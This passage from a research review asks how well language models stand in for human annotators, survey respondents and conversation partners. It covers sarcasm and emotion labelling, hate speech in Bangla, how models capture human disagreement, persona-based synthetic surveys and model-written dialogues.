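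*You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,735 questions built from indirect and playful comments on Chinese social media, each with the preceding context and some plausible misreadings. People answered 90.8% correctly, while eight models averaged 68.7%. The models often recognised that a comment was ironic or playful but misjudged how the joke worked or what the writer was doing with it. A dataset that records only "ironic" or "not ironic" would not reveal this weakness.

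In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 short scenes that include sarcasm, passive aggression and other indirect speech. The hardest task was to name the speaker's emotion. Models chose the reference emotion about 25% of the time, while human majority agreement was 54%. Giving the models examples or having them reason step by step made little difference.

However, the human labels in this study are a weak standard. Three trained annotators chose from eight emotions, and all three agreed on only 14% of scenes. In one of those, a programmer has accidentally deleted most of the team's work for the day, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three chose sadness. In a scene where they disagreed, you tell a sibling who is skipping dinner duty again, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again." The annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy, and the reference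 answer became sadness. A model that answered "anger" would lose a point for a reading that many people would find reasonable. Chun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to remarks that have several valid readings, not to careless labelling.

### Content and tone in Estonian texts

A model can agree with people overall and still rely on different features of the text. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), four people rated 1,000 news articles and web texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and GPT-5's correlations with the same people ranged from 0.60 to 0.80. By this measure, GPT-5 could replace any one of them as well as another person could.

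The largest disagreements involved news stories full of quotations, and forum and blog posts with slang, emoticons and simple sentences. GPT-5 gave the news stories high scores because it counted the quoted opinions as part of the text's own subjectivity, whereas people apparently recognised that the journalist was only reporting them. The text with the largest gap consisted mainly of quotations, and GPT-5 scored it 70 points above the human average. People gave the forum and blog posts higher scores than GPT-5 did, while GPT-5's scores depended more on what the posts said.

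GPT-5's prompt defined a subjective text as one that expresses the thoughts and opinions of its author. GPT-5 broke this rule by letting quotations from other people raise the score too much. The definition did not mention slang, so on forum posts GPT-5 arguably followed the instructions more closely than people did, who used slang as a cue without being told to. Whether that is valuable intuition or a bias depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the impression a text makes or the opinions it expresses.

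People and GPT-5 also received different instructions. Gailit and colleagues discouraged people from explaining their scores, so that they would respond to each text as a whole, but required GPT-5 to explain every score. They also told GPT-5 not to lower a score because a text was unemotional. These instructions may have caused some of GPT-5's focus on content.

Human impressions were less stable than the model's scores. Four months later, two of the annotators rated 250 texts again, most of which had caused strong disagreement. Their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. One annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started to look for signs of objectivity. GPT-5's three runs correlated with each other at about 0.98, although its scores for one folk legend differed by 40 points.

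### Evaluative language in TED talks

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), students had more trouble than models labelling how speakers in TED talks express evaluations. The categories were Affect (the speaker's feelings), Judgement (of people's character or behaviour) and Appreciation (of things and events). Twenty-four students practised for a semester and labelled sentences from 22 talks. An experienced linguist labelled 440 of the sentences, and the researchers used these labels as the standard.

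The table gives average values of Krippendorff's alpha.

| Comparison | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and the linguist together | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the linguist | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the linguist | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the linguist | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models were closer to the linguist than the students were, but the comparison favours the models in two ways. The researchers chose the prompt that best matched the linguist's labels on a separate sample. The figure in the second row covers two students and the linguist together, so disagreement between the students lowers it. The students were also working in a foreign language, and Imamovic and colleagues mention tiredness and lack of interest as likely causes of error.

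Judgement was difficult for both students and models. The models found only 16% to 22% of the sentences that the linguist labelled Judgement, and labelled many of the rest Affect. For the sentence "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do", one student chose Judgement and the other Appreciation. The sentence describes a memory, but the researchers read it as mild criticism of the person. Both students could defend their choice, because the guidelines asked for the overall meaning of the sentence without saying whether stated or implied meaning should count. Because nobody recorded which kind of meaning each annotator had in mind, the study cannot show whether models do worse on implied evaluations than on stated ones. None of the alphas is high enough for the labels to be reliable training data.

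### Hate speech in Bangla

Social knowledge is especially important for judging hate speech, and models have less text to learn from in some languages than in others. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students had assigned each comment to one of six categories, such as violence, propaganda or not hateful. Even models that were fairly capable for their time did badly. GPT-4o Mini had an F-score of about 0.42 on comments in the politician category.

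The models' labels could also depend on the annotator identity given in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a mismatch rate of 31% when Hasan and colleagues changed the identity from "journalist" to "not journalist". Qwen 2.5 7B's rate was below 1% when they changed it from "female" to "not female".

Models that chose the wrong label still gave fluent reasons for it, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the label is correct. The explanations scored above 94% for similarity to human ones, even when the labels were poor. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measures tend to give high scores to almost everything, so this figure does not show that the reasoning was nearly right.

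Hasan and colleagues rated none of the models "human-like", but their standard was demanding. To get the top mark for classification, a model needed an F-score and a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.85, along with stable labels across identities. Many human annotators would fall short of that on subjective material. The categories also overlapped, since a threat can be violent, harmful and offensive at once. Accuracy rose when the researchers used fewer categories, and it rose most when they removed "offensive". Most of the models are now two or more years old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. The scores also don't show that larger models are worse annotators, because the researchers compared models of different generations and had to guess the size of several.

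### Four explanations of the gap

"The model lacks intuition" describes these failures without explaining them. The possible causes lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models have no lived experience | The gap remains after models receive full context, clear instructions and many human labels |
| Models lack unstated context and cannot ask for clarification | Supplying the context closes the gap, and people without the context make similar mistakes |
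| The instructions are vague | Clearer rules bring people closer to each other and models closer to people |
| Models have seen too few human judgements of this kind | Training on human labels closes the gap, which is widest in languages and tasks with little data |

The results for indirect questions and Chinese comments fit the lived-experience explanation best, because the models had the relevant context and people mostly agreed with each other, yet the models still did much worse than people. But RoBERTa has no lived experience either, and it came closer to people's emotion labels than any of the four larger models. People's judgements may come from experience, but a system without it can reproduce many of them by learning from the labels. To support a strong version of the explanation, researchers would have to show that such a system fails on new situations that people handle easily.

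Missing context is a better explanation when annotators have talked to each other. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that people can ask what a rule means, while a model normally has only the written text. In their study, three research assistants developed guidelines through repeated discussion, and three others received the finished version. Both groups labelled the purpose of messages in customer service conversations. Cohen's kappa was 0.61 within the first group and 0.23 within the second. Models tended to agree more with the second group.

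The first group evidently knew something that was not in the guidelines and that neither the other people nor the models had. A researcher who compared the models only with the first group might have concluded that the models lacked human intuition, when the difference came from discussions that only the first group had taken part in.

There is also good evidence that vague instructions matter. In the codebook experiment on Cold War documents, clearer rules helped both people and most recent models. Cheng and colleagues found that guidelines developed through discussion raised a model's kappa with expert labels by 0.1 to 0.5 on six tasks. Some improvement was likely, because the experts had used the same guidelines when labelling. The unclear rules for TED talks and the overlapping Bangla categories are consistent with this evidence. However, vagueness is a poor explanation for the results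 on indirect questions, because people had little trouble agreeing on those.

RoBERTa's advantage is the best evidence that models need more human judgements, though it may partly reflect the labelling habits of the GoEmotions annotators. The Bangla results are also consistent with this need, but Hasan and colleagues did not run the same test in a language with more data. In the TED study, Imamovic and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 60% of the linguist's sentences. Its F-score for finding evaluative sentences rose from 0.69 to 0.77, but its score for Affect fell from 0.74 to 0.17. A few hundred sentences may be too few for learning such fine distinctions, and the task also changed, since the fine-tuned model could assign several categories to one sentence.

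The gaps therefore seem to have different causes in different tasks. Much of the gap on emotion labels could come from undefined labels and a lack of training examples. The gap on implied meaning is harder to explain this way, because the models had the context and people agreed on the answer. To find out whether models lack something besides examples, researchers could fine-tune a strong model on thousands of human answers about indirect questions and then test it on kinds of situations it had not seen.

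### Whether models have intuition or tacit knowledge

Some researchers think that intuition is language models' strongest ability. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (Sun, 2024) defines intuition as understanding without explicit reasoning. People acquire it through repeated experience, which teaches them patterns they often cannot put into words. Sun argues that training gives a model something similar. A single sentence may contain no intuition, but a vast number of sentences from many sources can convey how people expect objects, minds and societies to behave. As the model adjusts to these patterns, it learns to apply them to new cases.

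Sun argues that a person can gain intuition from linguistic, sensory or physical experience, because language is part of the world people experience and the three kinds of experience mirror one another. This is his answer to the objection that reading about life differs from living it, though he concedes that language may express some intuitions only partly. On this view, models should do well on subjects people write a lot about and badly where people leave their reasoning unsaid. The contrast between gratitude and realization fits this prediction, as does models' trouble with indirect questions, since people rarely write down how they understood a hint.

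Sun thought that models were weaker at deliberate reasoning than at intuition. Cheng and colleagues suggest the reverse for newer models trained to reason at length, whose results varied widely between tasks. They suspect that this training favours analysis over the quick pattern recognition that annotation needs. Their results give this mixed support. In finding the point where a conversation broke down, the reasoning model o3-mini had a kappa of 0.22 with human labels, but another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had the highest kappa of all seven models, at 0.74.

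Tests of behaviour cannot fully settle the matter, because a model could give the right answers by memorising examples. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks what would have to be true inside a model for it to have tacit knowledge, meaning a rule that guides its behaviour although nobody has written the rule into the system. She adapts three conditions from the philosopher Martin Davies:

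1. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. Inputs with related meanings must share a feature that lets the system recognise them as related.
3. One internal mechanism must be responsible for the related answers, so that a change to it changes all of them.

Davies argued in 1990 that neural networks could not meet the second condition, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. The pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns do not need to be identical. Language models place words and phrases with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space, and she argues that this closeness is enough for the same mechanism to process them.

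For the third condition, she relies on an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They changed a small part of the network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave answers consistent with Rome when they phrased the question differently, while most unrelated facts stayed the same. If GPT-J had memorised each sentence separately, changing one answer would not have changed the others.

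Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to related questions, and sometimes they affected unrelated ones. Other researchers found that changes elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that the method had located where the model stored the fact. She also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word for such a mechanism.

The experiment concerned simple facts, and a model might store the location of a building in this way without having a similar mechanism for interpreting hints. To show that a model has tacit knowledge of sarcasm, researchers would have to find a mechanism that responds when someone gives warm thanks for a useless present. Disabling it should change how the model interprets the watering-can reply and others like it, but not sincere thanks.

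## Disagreement among people and differences between groups

A model could interpret every hint as most people do and still give a poor record of human judgement, because people often disagree about the same text. Some texts are ambiguous because information is missing, but people can also disagree about a clear one. Khurana and colleagues give the example of "I hate boomers", where people differ on whether a generation can be a target of hate speech.

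Extra context should help readers of an ambiguous text agree, but it probably won't settle the question about boomers. For a text like that, researchers need to know what share of people hold each view, and preferably which people. They can get this distribution from a model in three main ways.

| Method | What the researcher asks for | Source of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | A label, many times over | Randomness in the model's output |
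| Stated distribution | The percentage of people who would choose each label | The model's estimate of how people differ |
| Persona prompts | A label, each time from the viewpoint of a different described person | The descriptions and what the model associates with them |

### Why many runs are not many readers

When one model labels a comment ten times, its answers differ because the program picks at random from the same set of probabilities, not because of the different experiences and values that lead ten people to label it differently.

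Suppose a model gives "not hateful" a probability of 95% for each of two comments at a temperature of 1. People all agree that the first comment is harmless, but they split 60/40 on the second. To reproduce that split, a researcher would have to reduce the odds from 19 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which takes a temperature of

T = ln 19 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 7.3.

At this temperature, the model also splits 60/40 on the first comment, which nobody found hateful. A higher temperature makes the model's labels vary more on every text, so it can match human disagreement only if the model's probabilities were already closer together on the texts that divide people. The emotion study by Inoshita and colleagues suggests this is often not the case, since 40 runs per comment at various temperatures still gave distributions far from people's.

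People are also fairly consistent from one text to the next. If the same four readers out of ten object to two comments about boomers, 40% of readers object to both. A model that labels each comment objectionable in a random 40% of its runs will label both objectionable in only 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). The split for each comment matches the human one, but the model's data doesn't show that one group of readers objects to this kind of remark.

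### Perfect accuracy without the minority

Suppose ten people label 100 comments about older people. Six find none of the comments hateful, while the other four, all over 65, find every one hateful. The majority label is "not hateful" each time, so a model that always gives this label is 100% accurate against the majority labels. It matches 600 of the 1,000 individual judgements, and the 400 it misses all come from the same four people.

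A majority vote among the ten people would produce the same 100 labels, but a team that kept the individual labels could still find the four dissenters. With only the model's labels, the team couldn't tell that anyone disagreed.

Smaller minorities are even easier to overlook. If 10% of people find a comment hateful and a model never labels it hateful, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.05, even if that 10% includes everyone the comment insults. Khurana and colleagues therefore recommend checking separately whether the model's percentages match people's and whether its output includes every relevant perspective. They attribute the loss of minority views partly to training on majority labels and partly to tuning chatbots towards what most people prefer.

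### Asking the model for percentages

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared repeated sampling with stated distributions. They used five datasets on hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments and preferences between chatbot answers, and kept only items with more than three human labels. For sampling, they asked the model for the label people would most likely choose and ran each prompt ten times. For the stated distribution, they asked the model what proportion of annotators would give the positive label, such as "hateful". The prompts included the original annotation guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree.

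The researchers made this comparison in 120 settings, which combined four model sizes, three approaches to reasoning, the five datasets, and prompts with or without examples. They used two measures of disagreement, where p is the share of people who gave the positive label:

- Variance correlation compares p(1 − p) for people with the same quantity for the model. It is high when the model's answers are most divided on the texts that divide people.
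- Distribution error is the average absolute difference between p and the model's estimate of p.

Each measure misses something that the other detects. If 20% of people call a comment hateful and the model estimates 80%, the variance is 0.16 in both cases, but the model reverses the proportions.

Ni and colleagues tested 1,000 random items from each dataset and 200 contested ones. An item was contested if at least two people had disagreed with the majority and the minority share was between a third and a half. The table shows how often the stated distribution gave the better result.

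| Measure | Items | Stated distribution better |
|---|---|---|
| Variance correlation | Random | 95.0% of settings |
| Distribution error | Random | 92.5% |
| Distribution error | Contested | 98.3% |
| F-score for the majority label | Random | 28.3% |

Asking a model to state the distribution of human labels was clearly better for predicting disagreement than sampling its answers repeatedly, although sampling was usually better for predicting the majority label. This is a problem for the common practice of running a model several times and assuming that people would agree on the labels that never change. Ni and colleagues warn that a model may give the same label on every run to a text that people disagree about.

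The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the difference. The sampling prompt asked for the most likely label, so a model that correctly predicted a 60/40 split among people should still name the majority label all ten times. Asking for the model's own reading might have produced more variation. The study is therefore good evidence against this way of sampling, but weaker evidence that a model's probabilities contain no information about disagreement.

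The percentages that models stated were not very accurate either. On contested items, their average error was 0.21 to 0.26, depending on the reasoning approach and whether the prompt included examples. Always answering "50%" would have given an error of at most 0.17 on these items, although that would require first identifying which items were contested.

Fine-tuning on human labels helped on most datasets. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on thousands of items, using the share of people who chose each label. On random hate speech items, the better of the two had a variance correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. On preferences between chatbot answers, its correlation was only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best large model, and the large models also did better on contested hate speech. Fine-tuning is a good option for a team that already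 has many labels per item, but most teams turn to a model because they don't have those labels.

### What reasoning changed

Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. It could help a model consider how different people would respond, or it could lead the model to settle on one answer. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same underlying networks. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length by rewarding answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The chat models had learned from human preferences between answers, and the researchers tested them with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

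On contested items, the reasoning models predicted the distribution better than the chat models in only 18% of 50 settings. But step-by-step reasoning improved the chat models' predictions in 70% of settings. The table gives the average distribution error on contested items across the five datasets (lower is better).

| Model | No examples in prompt | Five examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
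| Chat model, step by step | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning model | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The differences are modest. Without examples, the reasoning models were slightly better on average than chat models that answered immediately. On random items, the reasoning models had a lower distribution error in 62% of settings. Making them reason for longer seldom helped. The drawback of reasoning models therefore seems specific to texts on which people are deeply divided.

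To look for a cause, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's text treated the guidelines as rules that everyone would apply in the same way, while V3's text considered people from different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suspect that R1's approach comes partly from training on questions with one correct answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training otherwise identical models on different kinds of question. The models are also nearly two years old, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

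Larger models usually had better F-scores for predicting the majority label, but on items that annotators disagreed on, the benefit of size was small and varied between datasets. Using a larger model may therefore improve the score that most studies report without capturing the minority's judgments much better.

### Asking the model to be someone

A stated distribution shows how large a minority is but not who belongs to it. Persona prompts are meant to supply that information. The researcher describes a person, for example a 70-year-old retired nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and asks the model to answer as that person would. By repeating this with many descriptions, the researcher creates a simulated group that can be divided by age, party or any other attribute described.

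Survey researchers often have models answer as personas, and they can compare the results with real people's answers. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas defined by demographic and political traits and answer questions about their feelings toward various social and political groups. According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), which reviews this work, the average answers could look close to people's while the variation in answers and the relationships between them differed. The review also cites a study in which models' answers showed less diversity of opinion within groups than people's did. Choosing personas in the same proportions as the real population does not correct this, because people of the same age, sex and region still disagree with each other.

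Demographic descriptions also explain only a small part of how people label texts. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that persona attributes account for less than 10% of the variance in human annotations. Because this figure describes human labels, it limits what even a perfect simulation of a demographic profile could achieve, although the paper presents it as a sign that models play their roles poorly. The rest of the variance comes from differences between texts, differences between people with the same profile, and error.

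A model may also react too strongly to a profile. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests this by changing one demographic field at a time. The models' answers changed with every field, and some of these effects had no support in human data. The simulated answers also covered too narrow a range. A researcher could not tell from the simulation alone whether a difference between two simulated groups existed among people.

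### Exaggerated and erased group differences

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published a comparison of high-quality opinion polls with "digital twins", which are personas built from the profiles of individual people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, explains that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

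Other studies found that models made groups look too similar. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to politics and values. Depending on the subject, the models exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most.

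Both errors could arise if each persona gave its group's most common answer instead of varying as members of the group do. The table shows two questions on which the real gap between groups A and B is 20 percentage points.

| | People in A who agree | People in B who agree | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 points |
| Question 2 | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 0 points |

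On question 1, the majorities are on opposite sides, so every simulated member of A agrees and every simulated member of B disagrees. On question 2, both majorities agree, so the difference disappears. Both groups are unanimous on both questions, an extreme version of the nearly universal answers in the Pew study. Real models are less rigid, and none of these studies shows that this is the cause. It also can't explain the reversed differences in *Necessary for What?*, which would require a model to be wrong about which answer a group prefers.

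In Ratto's results, the persona answers were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. The example above shows how this can happen. If groups A and B are the same size, the overall average on question 2 is 65%, which is wrong by 10 points for each group. The simulated answer of 100% is wrong by 25 points for A and 45 points for B.

Across all questions, the models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They erased differences in people's reports of access to services, among other things. *Necessary for What?* found that differences in circumstances were preserved, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The two studies used different questions and may have meant different things by "circumstances". Ratto also found that different models could misrepresent the same group in different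 ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

Surveys are only indirect evidence about annotation. When people label a comment, its wording may affect their choice more than their background does. A survey question about government or religion gives a model much less information beyond the profile. Persona prompts might therefore do less damage in labelling than in opinion research. But the study of Bangla hate speech found that, with at least one older model, changing the annotator's stated identity could change many labels. A team that wants labels from a particular group still needs some real labels from that group to know whether the persona helps.

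### Turning written reactions into ratings

A 2025 study by the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, had a more favourable result. It used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. Each survey asked people how likely they were to buy a product, on a scale from 1 to 5. When models playing consumers had to give a number directly, the distribution of their ratings was unrealistic.

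The researchers instead had the model write a short reaction to the product as a consumer with a given profile. A second program used embedding similarity to compare the reaction with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. If "I might try it if it were cheaper" is closest to the statement for 3 but also fairly close to the one for 4, the method divides the response between those ratings. Adding up many responses gives a distribution of ratings for the product.

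The study reports that this method reached 90% of human test–retest reliability. To get this figure, the researchers correlated the products' average ratings from simulated consumers with the averages from real consumers, then divided the result by the correlation expected between two samples of real consumers. If two human samples correlated at 0.80, for example, a score of 90% would mean that the simulated and human averages correlated at 0.72. The score shows that the method was good at telling which products people liked more. It does not show which people liked them, or mean that the method predicted 90% of people's answers.

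A separate measure compared the full distributions of simulated and real ratings. It equals 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale), and the method scored above 0.85. This is better evidence that the simulated consumers varied roughly as much as real ones. But the right number of low ratings could still come from the wrong people, as in the example with the two comments about boomers.

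The result may also depend on the kind of question. People have written a great deal online about familiar products such as toothpaste. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports much worse results for new public-opinion questions. In its first test, the company gave GPT-4o-mini profiles of 1,500 real respondents and asked about approval of Donald Trump, voting intentions and housing rules, the last of which was a new question. Verasight runs surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, just as a consultancy that builds simulations has an interest in the opposite one.

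A study of consumers described in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) found that consistency between simulations is a poor guide to their accuracy. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three samples of real people, for a total of 11,648 responses and 123 survey variables. One of their methods created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample. Over time, the synthetic samples became good at reproducing each other but not equally good at reproducing people.

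## Synthetic conversations between people

A synthetic conversation needs at least two simulated people who know different things, respond to each other and sometimes misunderstand each other, whereas a simulated survey respondent answers one question at a time. Developers generate these conversations because real ones are expensive to record and transcribe, and often private. They use the synthetic conversations to train chatbots, study how groups behave and give professionals practice in skills such as negotiation. Models also simulate customers in tests of AI assistants, replacing only one side of the conversation.

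### From seed to finished dialogue

Generation usually starts with a seed, a short description that makes each conversation different. The seed may give a topic, a persona or a goal for each speaker. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) used summaries of 100 anonymous job histories as seeds.

Models often write the seeds too, which affects everything generated from them. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models invent roles for people in a chatroom. Depending on the model, 27% to 62% of the roles were professionals, such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations make up 40% of the world's workers, but no more than about 6% of any model's invented roles.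 Job titles in books also lean towards professionals, so the models may be reproducing what people write about.

The developer then either has one model write the whole script in a single response or has two agents take turns. Each agent is a model with its own instructions, though both often use the same model. An agent normally sees only its instructions and the conversation so far. In the job interviews, only the candidate agent had the job history, so the interviewer agent had to ask about it. Taking turns used about six times as many tokens as writing a script, because each agent has to process the whole conversation again before every turn.

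Finally, the developer filters the results. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) generated scripts for 1,345 combinations of characters and situations and kept 1,252, dropping those too incomplete for GPT-4 to score. A filter like this removes faulty output, but it can also remove realistic scripts, because real conversations sometimes break off halfway.

| Step | What the developer controls | What can go wrong |
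|---|---|---|
| Seed | Topics, roles and goals | The people and problems are the ones a model finds typical |
| One model writes the script | Length, plot and ending | Each character acts on the other's secrets |
| Two agents take turns | What each speaker knows | Turns become long, and both speakers share one model's habits |
| Filter | Format and completeness | Confused or abandoned conversations disappear |

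### One writer who knows both sides

Zhou and colleagues measured how much private information a single writer reveals when writing both sides of a conversation. They gave GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 90 social situations in which each character had a private goal. In a bargaining task, the buyer and the seller each had a target price. In another, two strangers at a party each had a list of friends and had to find out whether they had one in common.

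When one model wrote the whole script, 94% of the bargaining conversations ended in a sale. When two agents talked to each other, 30% did, and characters tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. In the party conversations, the shared friend's name came up on average 13% of the way through a script and 39% of the way through a two-agent conversation. In one script, a guest asks what brings the other to the party and then, almost at once, asks "do you know Jacob?", who is the shared friend. A guest who couldn't see the other guest's list would have needed luck to start with that name.

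Zhou and colleagues also had two agents take turns while each could read the other's goals and secrets. In the party task, these agents achieved their goals about as well as the characters in scripts, so access to hidden information explains the scripts' success there. In bargaining, they did much worse than the scripts even with this access. A model that writes both characters apparently also steers them towards a happy ending. Fine-tuning on scripts can pass this tendency on to other models. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on scripts, its agents closed 93% of sales, even though they could not see each other's goals.

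The study had no human bargainers, so it doesn't show which rate of sales is realistic. Human raters found the scripts more natural than the two-agent conversations, probably in part because the agents were long-winded. De Baer and colleagues got the opposite result for job interviews. They asked a language model which of two interviews was less likely to be AI-generated. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-agent interview won 71% of comparisons with scripts, the script won 2%, and the rest were ties.

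The studies used different models, tasks and judges, and De Baer and colleagues told their agents to keep turns short. Both of their judge models favoured interviews with longer individual turns, which probably put human raters off. De Baer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people about dialogue quality 66% of the time. The 71% is therefore not a measure of how human the interviews were.

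### Child–adult talk without fragments

*Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compares TinyDialogues, a collection of conversations GPT-4 wrote for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15, with transcripts of real conversations with toddlers and older children, in classrooms and between adults.

The vocabulary of the synthetic conversations looked about right. In both collections, speakers used more abstract words as children got older, and the variety of words was similar except at the youngest ages. The sentences, however, were very different. In the table, a fragment is an utterance without a predicate, such as "the red one", and a complex utterance has at least two predicates. Similarity is measured with embeddings and is higher when a turn is closer in meaning to the one before it.

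| Conversations | Fragments | Complex utterances | Similarity between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, toddlers | 46% | 9% | 0.30 |
| Real, older children | 39% | 14% | 0.26 |
| Real, classrooms | 31% | 27% | 0.27 |
| Real, adults | 38% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Synthetic, age 2 | 30% | 51% | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, age 5 | 5% | 66% | 0.46 |
| Synthetic, age 10 | 2% | 75% | 0.41 |
| Synthetic, age 15 | 1% | 83% | 0.38 |

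Utterances in the synthetic conversations for two-year-olds averaged 8.2 tokens, longer than in real conversations between adults. The synthetic adults' very long turns raised the average, as the synthetic toddlers spoke even more briefly than real ones. From age five, both speakers' utterances were too long. Ungrammatical utterances became rare in the synthetic data, while real children and adults kept producing them. The program that judged grammar was trained mainly on data from children aged two to five, so its results for older speakers are less reliable.

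The real conversations are also an imperfect match. For example, talk between adults stands in for conversations with a 15-year-old. But every real collection had at least 31% fragments, so a better match is unlikely to eliminate the difference for the older ages. TinyDialogues came from a fairly simple prompt and a model that is now old, and newer models with better prompts might do better.

### Why fragments and repairs are data

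Bunzeck and Padovani argue that fragments, repairs and short acknowledgements are an essential part of spoken interaction, though a transcriber tidying up a conversation may see them as clutter. If a parent asks "Which cup do you want?" and the child says "red", the one-word answer shows that the child understood the question. A listener who says "uh-huh" in the middle of a story tells the speaker to go on. When a passenger says "turn left, no, right", the driver has to replace "left" with "right" and keep "turn".

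A tidy version of the passenger's remark would keep the direction but lose the correction. That loss matters a great deal to a researcher who studies how people correct themselves, or to a developer whose system has to follow the driver in real time, though not to a researcher who only wants to know where people were going. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues similarly argue that misunderstandings and interruptions are integral to realistic simulations of social interaction.

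### Alignment between speakers

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, grammar and ideas, which researchers call alignment. Whether synthetic speakers align too much depends on which of these is measured. In the child–adult data, neighbouring turns shared single words about equally often in real and synthetic conversations, but were clearly more similar in meaning in the synthetic ones. Grammatical overlap ranged from 0.38 to 0.65 in the synthetic data and from 0.32 to 0.42 in the real data, though longer utterances leave more room for such overlap.

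*Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) compared model-written conversations with Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls. It found exaggerated alignment between simulated adults as well, and this alignment increased as the calls went on. The models also used coordination markers differently from people, often inappropriately, and their openings and closings differed from those in real calls. The synthetic transcripts did not consistently pass as human. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (2025), Bietti predicts that better models will narrow the gap but that key differences will probably remain.

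When one model writes both sides of a conversation, the speakers may sound alike only because they share the model's habits, so high overlap does not prove that they are adapting to each other. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports a similar distinction, with models showing more grammatical overlap than people but no more conditional reuse.

In real conversations, people can also adapt to each other gradually. In German conversations where one person taught another a board game, the teacher's sentences became simpler over time and closer in complexity to the learner's. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of convergence across several collections of human conversation. When people chatted with language models, none of the individual measures showed it. These were ordinary chatbot sessions,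 in which people often want a quick answer, so they are only indirect evidence about synthetic conversations between people.

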